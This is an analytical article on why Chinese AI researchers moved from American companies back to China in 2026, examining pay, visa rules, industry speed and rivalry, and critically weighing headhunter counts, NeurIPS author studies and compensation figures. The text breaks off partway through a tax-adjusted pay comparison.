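# Why AI researchers returned from the United States to China in 2026: pay, immigration rules, industry speed and rivalry

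## What the Financial Times reported in April 2026

In the year to April 2026, some AI researchers from China left jobs at American companies to work in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen. People from China who move back after studying or working abroad are called *haigui*, a pun on the Chinese word for "sea turtle", an animal that returns to the beach where it hatched. Zijing Wu reported on the researchers' return in the Financial Times on 9 April 2026, as part of a special report on high-growth Asian companies, and gave four main reasons for it: pay, US immigration rules, the speed at which Chinese industry puts AI to use, and the rivalry between the two countries.

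### A long record of staying

For decades, most Chinese students who earned doctorates in science and engineering at American universities stayed in the country afterwards. The stay rate is the share of foreign graduates who are still in the host country after a given number of years. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2025), a US government agency, found that 73% of people who earned US science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country about five years later. It put the rate at 83% for the 15,800 Chinese graduates in the group and 50% for the South Koreans. Its earlier estimate for Chinese graduates of 2015 to 2017 was 88%.

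Researchers who wanted to stay in the United States had to get one immigration document after another. A student enters on an F-1, the US student visa. Optional Practical Training (OPT) then lets the student work for a limited time in their field of study. An employer that wants to keep the graduate usually applies for an H-1B, the main US temporary work visa for skilled professionals, and most private employers compete for a fixed number of these each year. The last step is the green card, or permanent residence, which lets the holder live and work in the country without a visa or an employer's sponsorship.

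American AI research came to rely heavily on Chinese researchers. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports a 2020 estimate by the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China, that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent and that most of them worked for American companies and universities. The institute drew its sample from researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading yearly AI conference whose author lists show where top researchers study and work. Those lists don't give nationality, so analysts use the first degree as a rough substitute, and "Chinese-origin researcher" in this literature usually means someone who took a first degree at a university in China.

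In late 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, returned to that sample in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because all 100 had reached the United States by 2019, their choices are a poor guide to what a researcher who finished a doctorate in 2024 will do. The warning sign for Sheehan and Zhuang was that a growing share of talented people appeared to be never leaving China.

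Four months before the Financial Times article, the evidence showed high retention among established researchers, with some doubt about younger researchers.

### The names and the number

Zijing Wu named four returnees: Wu Yonghui, who left a senior post at Google DeepMind to lead large language model development at ByteDance; Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent; Roger Jiang, a former OpenAI scientist who founded a robotics start-up in Shenzhen; and Zhou Hao, who moved from Google DeepMind to Alibaba.

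The article's only measure of the movement's size came from three headhunters who specialise in AI and work from China and San Francisco. They told the Financial Times that over the previous 12 months they had helped more than 30 US-based researchers move to China, up from a low single-digit number the year before. The figure covers only hires that a headhunter helped to arrange. It excludes direct hires, moves to universities and the founding of companies, so it would not count Roger Jiang's start-up, even though the article mentions him alongside it. Headhunters also earn their living from such moves and have some interest in describing a lively market. This doesn't imply that they invented the number, but a second source is needed to corroborate it.

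### The four drivers and who vouches for each

Writers on migration divide motives into push factors, which make the current country less attractive, and pull factors, which make the destination more attractive. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, applies this distinction to Chinese researchers in the United States. Its pull factors include money, social status and a sense of taking part in national development. The Financial Times article presents pay and the speed of industry as pull factors, immigration rules as a push factor, and rivalry as mostly a push factor.

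The headhunters also said that pay for top AI researchers in China has surpassed Silicon Valley levels when adjusted for tax and the cost of living. A Chinese offer can therefore be well below an American one in dollars and still be worth more after these adjustments. The headhunters made a weaker claim about mid-level researchers, saying they feel they live better in China once they take into account property, household help and other amenities. This second claim is about comfort, so it could be true even of someone who took a pay cut.

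The article cited safety and schooling alongside pay as reasons for moving. Jonathan Zhou, a Harvard graduate who manages a quantitative fund, said he moved to Shanghai because he wanted a more demanding education and safer surroundings for his family. He works in finance, not at an AI lab, so his case is better evidence of Shanghai's appeal to parents than of the job market for people who train AI models.

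The writer's own judgement is that Silicon Valley debates the ethics of AI while China installs it across the economy, for example in driverless taxis in Beijing and AI-based trading in Shanghai. The writer acknowledges that the United States is adopting the same things, but says regulation and security concerns slow it down. Steve Hsu, a professor at Michigan State University, made a more concrete case. He told the paper that anyone working in hardware, especially robotics, needs to be in Shenzhen, because the city has at least 100 humanoid robot companies and an engineer there can get a broken part fixed far faster than in California. This explains well why Roger Jiang would build robots in Shenzhen, but it does much less to explain Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent, which had nothing to do with hardware parts.

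Zijing Wu argued in the article that geopolitical tension and stricter immigration rules have made it harder to move from a student visa to a green card, and that many engineers of Chinese origin in Silicon Valley no longer feel welcome. Wu wrote that these pressures from the American side, taken together, "may be" the most decisive factor. This tentative ranking does not separate the effect of visa rules, which can force out people who want to stay, from that of feeling unwelcome, which can also influence people who already hold green cards.

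The figures offered in support are about students deciding whether to go to the United States, rather than researchers returning from it. An official at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whom the paper did not name, said about 20% of the university's engineering graduates apply for US doctorates, down from about 50% before the pandemic. If the official's numbers are right, the fall is large. Hsu added that more and more of China's best students are staying in China, which he connected with both US immigration policy and the wider opportunities at home. Their decisions may well shrink the American workforce in time, but they do little to explain why someone with eight years in California and a job at Google would leave.

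The article also included evidence against its theme. Lu Zhang, founding partner of the Silicon Valley venture firm Fusion Fund, said the Bay Area was still the strongest place to incubate and develop technology, where capital circulates most efficiently and the network of peers and mentors is hard to match. A venture capitalist based there would be expected to think so, just as a headhunter would be expected to see a boom in moves to China. The article also reported that Meta had recently hired AI engineers away from Alibaba. Talent was therefore moving in both directions, but the article gave no figure for moves to the United States to compare with the 30.

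### What summaries left out

Within days the article was circulating in several languages, often without its qualifications. The South Korean broadcaster SBS News kept the adjustment for tax and living costs in its text but left it out of the headline, *미국서 복귀하는 중국 AI 인재들…"보수도 실리콘밸리 뛰어넘어"*, whose second half means that pay, too, has surpassed Silicon Valley. In Vietnam, VietNamNet described the push that the article said "may be" most decisive as the turning point, and stated the pay claim as fact without mentioning the headhunters.

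The count was distorted the most. Index.vn, also Vietnamese, reported in English that more than 30 AI researchers had left the United States for China, "a surge from just a few percent before". It left out the headhunters, so their own placements read as a national total. It also turned "low single-digit", which meant a handful of people, into a percentage without saying of what. Readers of this version would take 30 for the whole movement, which makes it look smaller than it may be, although the word "surge" makes it look larger.

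### The story after April

Hannah Miao and Jon Emont covered the subject for The Wall Street Journal in May, in a report that Mint carried. They followed Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing who booked a trip to Menlo Park when Meta announced that it would lay off 10% of its staff. Some of Sun's clients let him promise researchers salaries that match or exceed what they already earn in Silicon Valley, even before adjusting for China's lower cost of living. This appears to go further than the claim in the Financial Times. But Miao and Emont also wrote that US companies still generally offer much higher pay and a better work-life balance. The generous offers seem most likely to go to a small number of people, in which case both statements can be true.

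The report also cited a US government census in which four out of five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals who received American research doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to stay, and a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, of whom 59% planned to go back in 2025, up from 38% a year earlier. The two results need not conflict, because the first covers people finishing in the United States and the second covers students abroad generally, a year or more later. Mint's text also mentions a motive outside the four drivers, as some returnees felt that being Chinese made it harder to reach leadership roles in American workplaces. Jeff Li, a former Microsoft employee who moved back to Beijing at the end of 2021, had wanted to try product management and felt that US companies tended to hire Chinese staff as engineers. He was also on an H-1B and nervous about travelling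 abroad in case he could not get back in, so even in one person's case the career and visa motives are hard to separate.

In late May, Semafor reported that Beijing was restricting overseas travel by AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek, a sign that a return to China might become harder to reverse. In June, The Business Times carried *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), written for the Singapore magazine ThinkChina. The Chinese version, The Business Times' *归国者*, concedes that the number of returnees is still fairly small but notes that many hold senior positions. Liu also reports that more AI scientists have returned to academic posts than to companies, and that Chinese universities and new research institutes have recruited at least dozens since 2020. Few of these academics would appear in a corporate headhunter's records. Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, told Liu that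 money matters to returnees, as do meaningful work and the best place to do it.

Ma returned to the news in September with a study he wrote with Yang Binyi. They examined 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the conference's total according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6%, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The study records where researchers work, so one who has never left China raises the Chinese share as much as one who returns from San Francisco. That makes it evidence of something related to the April story but different, though some newspapers treated it as confirmation. Ma was more cautious about pay than the April headhunters, saying, according to InfoCom, that Chinese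 compensation had come fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

By November, coverage had shifted to founders and families. A Bloomberg report, relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), quoted Guo Yichen, an entrepreneur with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard who divides his time between Singapore and Beijing. Guo said investors, local governments, employees and customers in China all valued that background more than anyone in Silicon Valley would. The report also mentioned a researcher who lived apart from his wife while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later joined the Chinese model developer Zhipu. He said on a podcast that he had gone back because of her.

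## How many researchers are returning

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers who move from the United States to China. The only figure for the year to April 2026 comes from the three headhunters, who counted more than 30 placements, up from a low single-digit number the year before. Several groups have published much larger datasets since late 2025, but none shows that year's moves separately, so any estimate of the total has to combine figures that aren't directly comparable.

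### What the headhunters counted

Chinese companies also recruit researchers without headhunters. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes booths that Ant Group, Taobao and the short-video company Kuaishou ran at NeurIPS to look for returnees. Headhunters' records would not include founders, professors who applied to Tsinghua, or researchers who found jobs at those booths.

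The omission is probably large. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two founded companies and two took leadership jobs at large technology companies, so at most three could have been placements. If people who returned in 2025 and 2026 took the same mix of jobs, 30 placements would imply at least 100 returns. This estimate relies on only ten people, and if Chinese companies now hire a larger share of returnees than before, the true number of returns per placement is smaller.

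The count may also be too high if two headhunters worked on the same vacancy and both included the same researcher's move. A bigger problem is that placements could grow simply because companies use headhunters more. Suppose 100 researchers return every year. If headhunters handle three of them in the first year and 30 in the second, because companies have decided to search harder in California, placements rise tenfold while returns stay the same. Such an extreme case is unlikely, since a company that pays more people to look will probably persuade someone who would otherwise have stayed. The tenfold figure is also imprecise. It assumes that the "low single-digit number" was three, but it could have been two or four, which would make the rise fifteenfold or less than eightfold.

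The number of recent graduates returning to China for work rose only 12% from 2024 to 2025, according to data from the Chinese recruiting platform Zhaopin cited in *China's top tech minds are increasingly heading home*, a summary of Miao and Emont's report in The Wall Street Journal. Zhaopin's figure covers graduates from all fields, so returns among AI researchers could easily have grown faster, but they would have had to grow about 75 times as fast to match the placements.

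The headhunters' count supports the more modest claim that Chinese employers are trying harder to hire people in the United States and that a few dozen have accepted.

### How many leave in an average year

Sheehan and Zhuang come closest to measuring how often established researchers leave. They drew their sample of 100 people from a list of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, had compiled the list and recorded each researcher's first degree, graduate school and employer. Of the 87 who were still at US institutions in late 2025, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or postdocs.

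Ten of the 100 researchers in the sample left for China over six years, or about 1.7% a year. Sampling error alone means the true six-year figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, or roughly 0.8% to 3% a year. Sheehan and Zhuang put the historical long-term stay rate of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates at around 90%, so this group has behaved much like earlier ones.

The average may be a poor guide to 2026. Pandemic travel restrictions made moving difficult for about half of the six years, and ten people are too few to show whether departures sped up towards the end. Some of the 87 who stayed may also leave later. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a database with analysis by the China Research Collective, groups 10,969 AI researchers by the year of their doctorate and puts the usual delay before a return at seven to ten years. Someone who was halfway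 through a doctorate in 2019 would not have reached that point by 2025.

The same seven-year delay could explain part of what the headhunters noticed in 2025. The Atlas contains 164 people who finished doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 who finished in 2025, with the growth steepening after 2018. Some of that growth comes from people who took their doctorates in China and so are not returnees. But as the larger foreign-trained classes reach the age at which people tend to go back, the number of returnees will rise even if individuals are no more inclined to leave than before.

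Younger researchers may also be leaving at a higher rate. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers in the student's circle return to China. One student's acquaintances are not a representative sample, but the guess is well above the 10% in the 2019 group and covers people whom Sheehan and Zhuang's study excludes.

### How many have already gone back

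In March 2026 The Economist published a much higher figure. Its journalists drew a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors, and traced the authors' education and employment by the method MacroPolo had used for 2019 and 2022. The share of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad who were back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

The Economist's 28% and Sheehan and Zhuang's 10% can both be right, because they describe different people. Everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's group was in the United States in 2019, so the group excluded anyone who had already gone home, and its share of returnees began at zero. The Economist compared two sets of authors, six years apart. Its 28% includes people who returned at any time and from any country, provided they had a paper at the 2025 conference.

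Even a slow rate of return could explain more than half of the rise in the share of foreign-trained Chinese authors working in China, from 12% in 2019 to 28% six years later. If there were 100 such authors in 2019, 12 would have been in China and 88 abroad. If a tenth of those 88 returned over the next six years, nearly nine more would be in China and the share would reach 21%. The remaining seven points need another explanation, such as quicker returns among recent graduates, more returns from countries other than the United States, or a change in who publishes.

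Given The Economist's own caveats, it is quite plausible that the mix of researchers who publish has changed. Scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs. When a Chinese researcher finishes a doctorate at Berkeley, joins one of those labs and stops publishing, the author list loses someone who stayed in America, so the share of returnees among the remaining authors rises even though nobody has moved to China.

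In a study for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions and 80 had held some US affiliation. Most of those 80 are now in China, and 70.3% of all the researchers who had moved between countries ended up there.

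The 70% return rate does not apply to Chinese researchers abroad in general. It covers people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so most of them were bound to be in China. The same count at OpenAI would find most of the foreign-trained Chinese authors in California. The DeepSeek figures are more useful for showing how much one leading lab has relied on returnees. About 30% of the authors with known careers had some American experience, and these 80 people were the most accomplished group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. The Economist reported that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Both findings can be true if many of the American affiliations were short or belonged to authors outside the core.

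Johnston and Zegart also found that most of the 13 authors who had spent five or more years in the United States returned to China, and that a longer stay did not predict remaining in the United States. But the sample excludes nearly everyone who remained, so it can't show whether living there longer makes people more likely to stay.

The steepest recorded growth in returns is in sciences other than AI. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), summarises a working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues. They counted 31 returning scientists in 2004, 1,409 in 2022 and nearly 10,000 over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States. They used selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, plus some general science titles. They inferred ethnicity from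 names and recorded a return when an ethnically Chinese scientist's affiliation changed from overseas to China.

This method probably exaggerates the growth. It counts a scientist as having returned only if an overseas affiliation appears in the publication records before a Chinese one, and the records begin in 2003. Researchers returning in 2004 therefore had only about a year of earlier records in which an overseas affiliation could appear, while those returning in 2022 had nearly two decades. The 45-fold increase is too large for this to explain all of it. The figure is also a poor guide to returns in AI, where conferences matter more than journals.

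The same doubt about fields applies to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), which cites the Stanford numbers alongside Sheehan and Zhuang's. The article reports that more than a dozen very high-profile Chinese scientists left US posts for China in the first eight months of 2026. Its latest example, Chen Ye, works on quality control for semiconductors.

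### Where top researchers work, and the 30-to-1 ratio

The largest sample is in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study by Damien Ma and Yang Binyi that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 conference. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), Ma and Yang took researchers' self-reported career histories from OpenReview, the site that handles the conference's submissions. They processed the histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results. Of the 10,280 authors in the sample, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

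Some of the change since the 2022 edition could come from the method, because that edition used a much smaller random sample, while the newer sample was not random and included only people with complete online histories. The Economist's random sample also showed a Chinese lead, though a slightly smaller one, with 37% of authors at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones.

How far the American share fell is less certain. Ma and Yang put it at 46% in 2022, while Sheehan and Zhuang cite 42% from the original study of that year's conference. If the lower figure is right, the share fell by eight points instead of twelve.

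Neither number is a count of departures. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of researchers working in the United States who had a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points, while the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from 57% to 69%. Both shares could rise because the Chinese-origin group grew from 46% of all authors to 57%. In 2022, 43% of that group worked outside China, making up about 20% of all authors. In 2025, 31% did, making up about 18%. The American workforce's share of the field fell a good deal more, so Chinese-origin researchers became a larger part of that workforce. The conference also grew over those three years, so the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States has probably gone up.

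Ma and Yang's most widely repeated figure is a ratio of 30 to 1. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article in The Straits Times, describes the ratio as one researcher in China having "made the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in America. A reader could easily take this to mean that 30 people leave China for America for each one who goes back.

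In the original study, Ma and Yang define the 2022 figure as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. The 30 to 1 figure is the same comparison for 2025. Origin means the country of the first degree. If a researcher with a first degree from Tsinghua spends ten years at Google and then joins ByteDance, the larger side of the ratio loses one person and the smaller side stays the same. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley and then went home would count as a US-origin researcher in China.

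The ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the US to US-origin researchers in China depends on a small number of people in the second group. If about 35% of the US-based researchers in the sample are of Chinese origin, they number about 1,200, and a ratio of 30 to 1 implies around 40 US-origin researchers in China. The smaller 2022 sample must have contained only a handful, so the fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 may be partly due to chance.

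Ma and Yang's "brain gain" figures can be misread in a similar way. They show a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These are balances built up over whole careers, so a researcher who moved to Princeton in 1998 counts as much as one who arrived last year. Both figures are close to the number of people working in each country minus the number who took a first degree there. For the United States, 34% of the sample minus 13% is about 2,160 people.

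The series may not continue in its present form. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would refuse papers from institutions under US sanctions, then withdrew the rule four days later and apologised. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had stopped funding scientists to attend and had called for a boycott, and that the effects continued after the apology. If China's share of the 2026 author list falls, the boycott will be a more likely reason than researchers moving between countries.

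### Thirty people out of how many

None of these studies gives the number of Chinese-origin AI researchers working in the United States, but we can estimate it roughly from their figures. About 3,500 (34%) of the 10,280 authors in Ma and Yang's sample worked in the United States. The Economist found that roughly 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, which gives about 1,220 people. The sample covers 40% of the conference, so dividing by 0.4 gives a total of about 3,000.

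The 35% figure may be too low. KrASIA reports that 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had Chinese degrees, and adding Ma and Yang's four-point rise gives 42% for 2025. There is also an upper limit, because only 31% of Chinese-origin authors worked outside China, and some of them were in Singapore, Britain or Canada.

| Assumption | Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in the US | 30 placements as a share |
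|---|---|---|
| 35% of US-based authors | about 3,000 | 1.0% |
| 42% of US-based authors | about 3,700 | 0.8% |
| Every Chinese-origin author outside China is in the US | about 4,500 | 0.7% |

Thirty placements are about 1% of this pool. In an average year, 1.7% of the 2019 group left for China, and at that rate a pool of 3,000 would lose about 50 people a year. If their destinations matched those of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, no more than about 15 of the 50 would join established companies. Three headhunters alone reported twice that many. This is some evidence that the year to April 2026 was busier than the average since 2019, at least for corporate hiring. However, it relies on the destinations of ten people and assumes that the headhunters' candidates are the sort who publish at NeurIPS.

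That assumption is the weakest part of the comparison. An engineer who trains models at Google and hasn't published since 2021 could be among the 30 but would be missing from the 3,000. The pool also contains doctoral students, whom a headhunter looking for senior staff would mostly ignore. The 35% doesn't hold across the industry either. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a list that included marketing and design staff, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's new superintelligence lab identified half as being from China.

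The 30 returnees are an even smaller share under broader definitions of an AI researcher. The data firm Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Applying the same 35% to that number gives about 4,900 people of Chinese origin, of whom 30 is 0.6%. All of these percentages understate total returns because they exclude everyone who returned without using one of the three headhunters. If the true number was 100, it would be about 3% of the pool of 3,000, at the top of the range consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

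An annual loss of 1% to 3% would not empty American labs, particularly while new graduates keep replacing those who leave, but the returnees could matter a great deal to the companies they join. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in the 2019 group, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

### Staying in China in the first place

China's share of top researchers has grown mainly because more of them never leave. A Tsinghua official told the Financial Times that the share of the university's engineering graduates applying for US doctorates had fallen from about 50% to about 20%. This is one official's estimate for one university, and it covers applications, not enrolment. But Tsinghua graduates made up 4% of the authors in The Economist's 2025 sample, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading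 American institution.

The Economist found the same shift in conference data. Roughly a third of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Ma and Yang used a different sample but got almost the same figures, 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025.

The Economist's figures can also be used to estimate how many researchers returned to China and how many never left, assuming that everyone who studied only in China also works there. Of every 100 authors with Chinese first degrees in 2019, 33 were in China, and 12% of those who had studied abroad had returned. This implies that about 76 went abroad to study, of whom about nine came back, and about 24 never left. In 2025, 68 were in China and the return rate was 28%, which implies that about 44 went abroad, of whom about 12 came back, and about 56 never left.

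| Per 100 authors with Chinese first degrees | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Never left | 24 | 56 |
| Went abroad and returned | 9 | 12 |
| Still abroad | 67 | 32 |

Returnees account for about three points of the 35-point rise in the share working in China, and people who never left account for the other 32. This split is approximate because some researchers educated only in China take jobs abroad, but moderate errors would not change which group is larger. The Economist separately found that about three fifths of Chinese graduates now continue their studies in China, which is consistent with the 56% figure.

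The number of returnees has still grown, because authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 29% of the conference in 2019 to 51% in 2025. Returnees were 9% of that group in 2019 and 12% in 2025, so their share of all authors rose from less than 3% to about 6%. In a conference of 25,677 authors, that would be roughly 1,600 returnees from all countries and all years. Thirty new arrivals are a small addition to that total.

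Fewer people leaving China today will also mean fewer returning later. Researchers usually return seven to ten years after they leave, so a Tsinghua engineer who decides against an American doctorate in 2026 is one fewer potential returnee in the mid-2030s. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Times Higher Education that the loss to the United States from the shrinking supply of Chinese students and postdocs "may ultimately be larger than the departures".

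*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. These figures are a poor fit for the Chinese case because they come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent outside China. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* likewise describes Zeki's 2025 report as covering around 800,000 people in 115 countries, excluding China. Such data would not show a researcher's arrival in Beijing, and it is unclear how well they capture a student's move from Beijing to Boston.

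The 89% may reflect departures as well as arrivals. The chapter's only series on mobility is net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, and Stanford HAI's web version of the chapter places the 89% claim directly above the net-flow chart. That series fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% comes from the same series, more departures could explain part of the drop, and arrivals could have fallen by less than the wording implies. The values are averages over 12 months, so 26.0 probably means 26 people a month, or about 300 a year. On that measure, which excludes China, the United States was still gaining researchers in 2025.

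## Pay offers and what they are worth after tax and living costs

The three headhunters who counted the placements also told the Financial Times that top AI researchers earn more in China than in Silicon Valley after tax and living costs. Chinese companies raised their offers between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. Whether a researcher gains by accepting one depends mostly on how much of their American pay is stock and how much of their income they save.

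### What Chinese companies offer

Most AI jobs in China pay far less than the packages that make the news. According to the Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026), employers were offering graduate AI engineers an average of 17,038 yuan a month in March 2026, or about $30,000 a year. Interns earn less, and Yicai's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns* reports a top rate of 500 yuan ($73) a day for research and product interns at ByteDance, and between 100 and a little over 400 yuan for other posts. For experienced staff, *Chinese Robot Maker Ubtech Offers Up to USD18 Million a Year* (Tang, 2026) cites a survey by the workplace platform Maimai in which average salaries for AI roles reached 60,738 yuan a month, or about $106,000 a year.

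A doctorate from abroad can bring a much better offer. The Business Times describes a postdoctoral researcher at a university in Singapore who had offers from China before graduating. Leading technology companies offered technical management jobs at 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (about $290,000 to $435,000), roughly ten to fifteen times the average for a graduate engineer. Universities offered associate professorships, with the authority to supervise graduate students and build a research team. This is one person's account, but it is the clearest available guide to what a Chinese company will pay a strong candidate fresh from a doctorate.

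Pay offers for the most senior jobs are larger, but their value is much less certain. In April 2026 UBTech, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen, advertised for a chief scientist at between 15 million and 124 million yuan a year ($2.2 million to $18 million). Most coverage quoted only the upper figure. Tang reports that the package includes benefits and equity as well as cash. UBTech lost 790 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 2 billion, and paying 124 million in cash would have taken about 6% of that revenue. Shares would presumably make up a large part of any offer near the top of the range.

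The pay reported for Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent has even weaker support. *29-Year-Old AI Researcher Moves for Unprecedented Compensation*, in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, says Tencent reportedly offered as much as 100 million yuan. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* traces the figure, about $14 million, to speculation in the Chinese media, and adds that Tencent dismissed it as a rumour on its official WeChat channel. Tencent gave no other number, so Yao's pay is unknown. Yao's role is better documented. Tencent made Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025 and seven months later put Yao in charge of a merged division for all its foundation models, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*.

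A similar sum was reported in April 2026, when ByteDance hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek. According to *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026), the Chinese business outlet LatePost cited unnamed sources who said Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan a year, depending on how the stock options are valued. Guo moved from one Chinese company to another, but a returnee of the same standing could presumably ask ByteDance for similar pay.

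ByteDance's wider pay changes are better documented than any single package. In December 2025 it enlarged its bonus pool by 35% and its budget for salary rises by 150%, and raised the minimum and maximum pay in its grades, according to tech360.tv (2025), citing the Chinese outlet The Paper. In 2026 it also offered staff at Seed, its AI research division, "Doubao shares", whose value depends on Seed's business rather than ByteDance's as a whole. Accounts differ on how staff get them. Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes an option to buy units at $13 each. A source in Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"* denied there was any formal subscription and said staff could instead take their year-end bonuses in the shares.

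By August the internal price of ByteDance's Doubao virtual shares had risen 30%, from $13.08 in April to $17.02, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent*. ByteDance also began letting some staff swap part of their cash salary for shares, with a cap of 20% to 30%, depending on rank. But for certain employees the shares were expected to make up only about 5% of total pay, so a 30% rise in the price adds about 1.5% to their package.

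As recently as July 2025, Mint's opinion column *China could yet trump the US in a global scramble* described Chinese companies as less able to spend lavishly on talent, because private investment in AI was nearly 12 times as large in the United States. Competition among employers in China did much to change that. Benzinga describes the Doubao shares as an attempt to stop rivals from poaching ByteDance's staff. The same competition helps researchers in California when they negotiate with a company that has just raised pay for its staff.

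### What American companies pay

American AI companies disclose pay mostly as averages across all staff or as packages for executives, so any comparison by level is rough. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across about 4,000 employees. Even without salary, that is more than three times the best company offer to the postdoc in Singapore. But the average is a poor guide to what a new recruit would receive, because early employees and senior researchers may hold much more stock than anyone else.

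Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). This too is an average over all employees, including those who do no research. It may also understate what staff were earning. As of June 2026, Anthropic had recorded no expense for its restricted stock units (promises of shares that depend on continued service) because they also depended on the company going public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

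For the most senior jobs, the top of UBTech's pay range is almost exactly what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his package at $17.96 million, of which only $654,167 was salary. The rest was mostly stock units and options, plus $2.75 million for personal security.

CTech reports that Meta's offers in the summer of 2025 were worth hundreds of millions of dollars in salary and stock, with some as high as $1 billion. It also reports that some researchers and engineers at OpenAI received one-time bonuses of several million dollars. No reported Chinese package comes near Meta's largest offers, but very few people received those, so most researchers would not give one up by leaving.

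### Turning an American salary into a Chinese one

Adjusted pay measures how much a salary can buy after tax:

adjusted pay = gross pay × (1 − tax rate) ÷ local price level

If we set the American price level at 1, two jobs have equal adjusted pay when:

Chinese salary = American salary × (1 − US tax rate) ÷ (1 − Chinese tax rate) × Chinese price level

The calculations here put Chinese prices at 62% of American ones, the approximate figure from the World Bank's 2021 price comparison. They use an exchange rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate in spring 2026. "Tax" includes compulsory social contributions. The American figures use 2026 federal rates and California's 2025 income thresholds, which the state adjusts only slightly each year for inflation.

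An unmarried researcher in California who earns $400,000, a round number for mid-career pay, owes about $95,000 in federal income tax and about $39,000 in state income tax and disability insurance. Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health contributions, take another $19,000. The researcher keeps about $247,000, so the overall tax rate is 38%.

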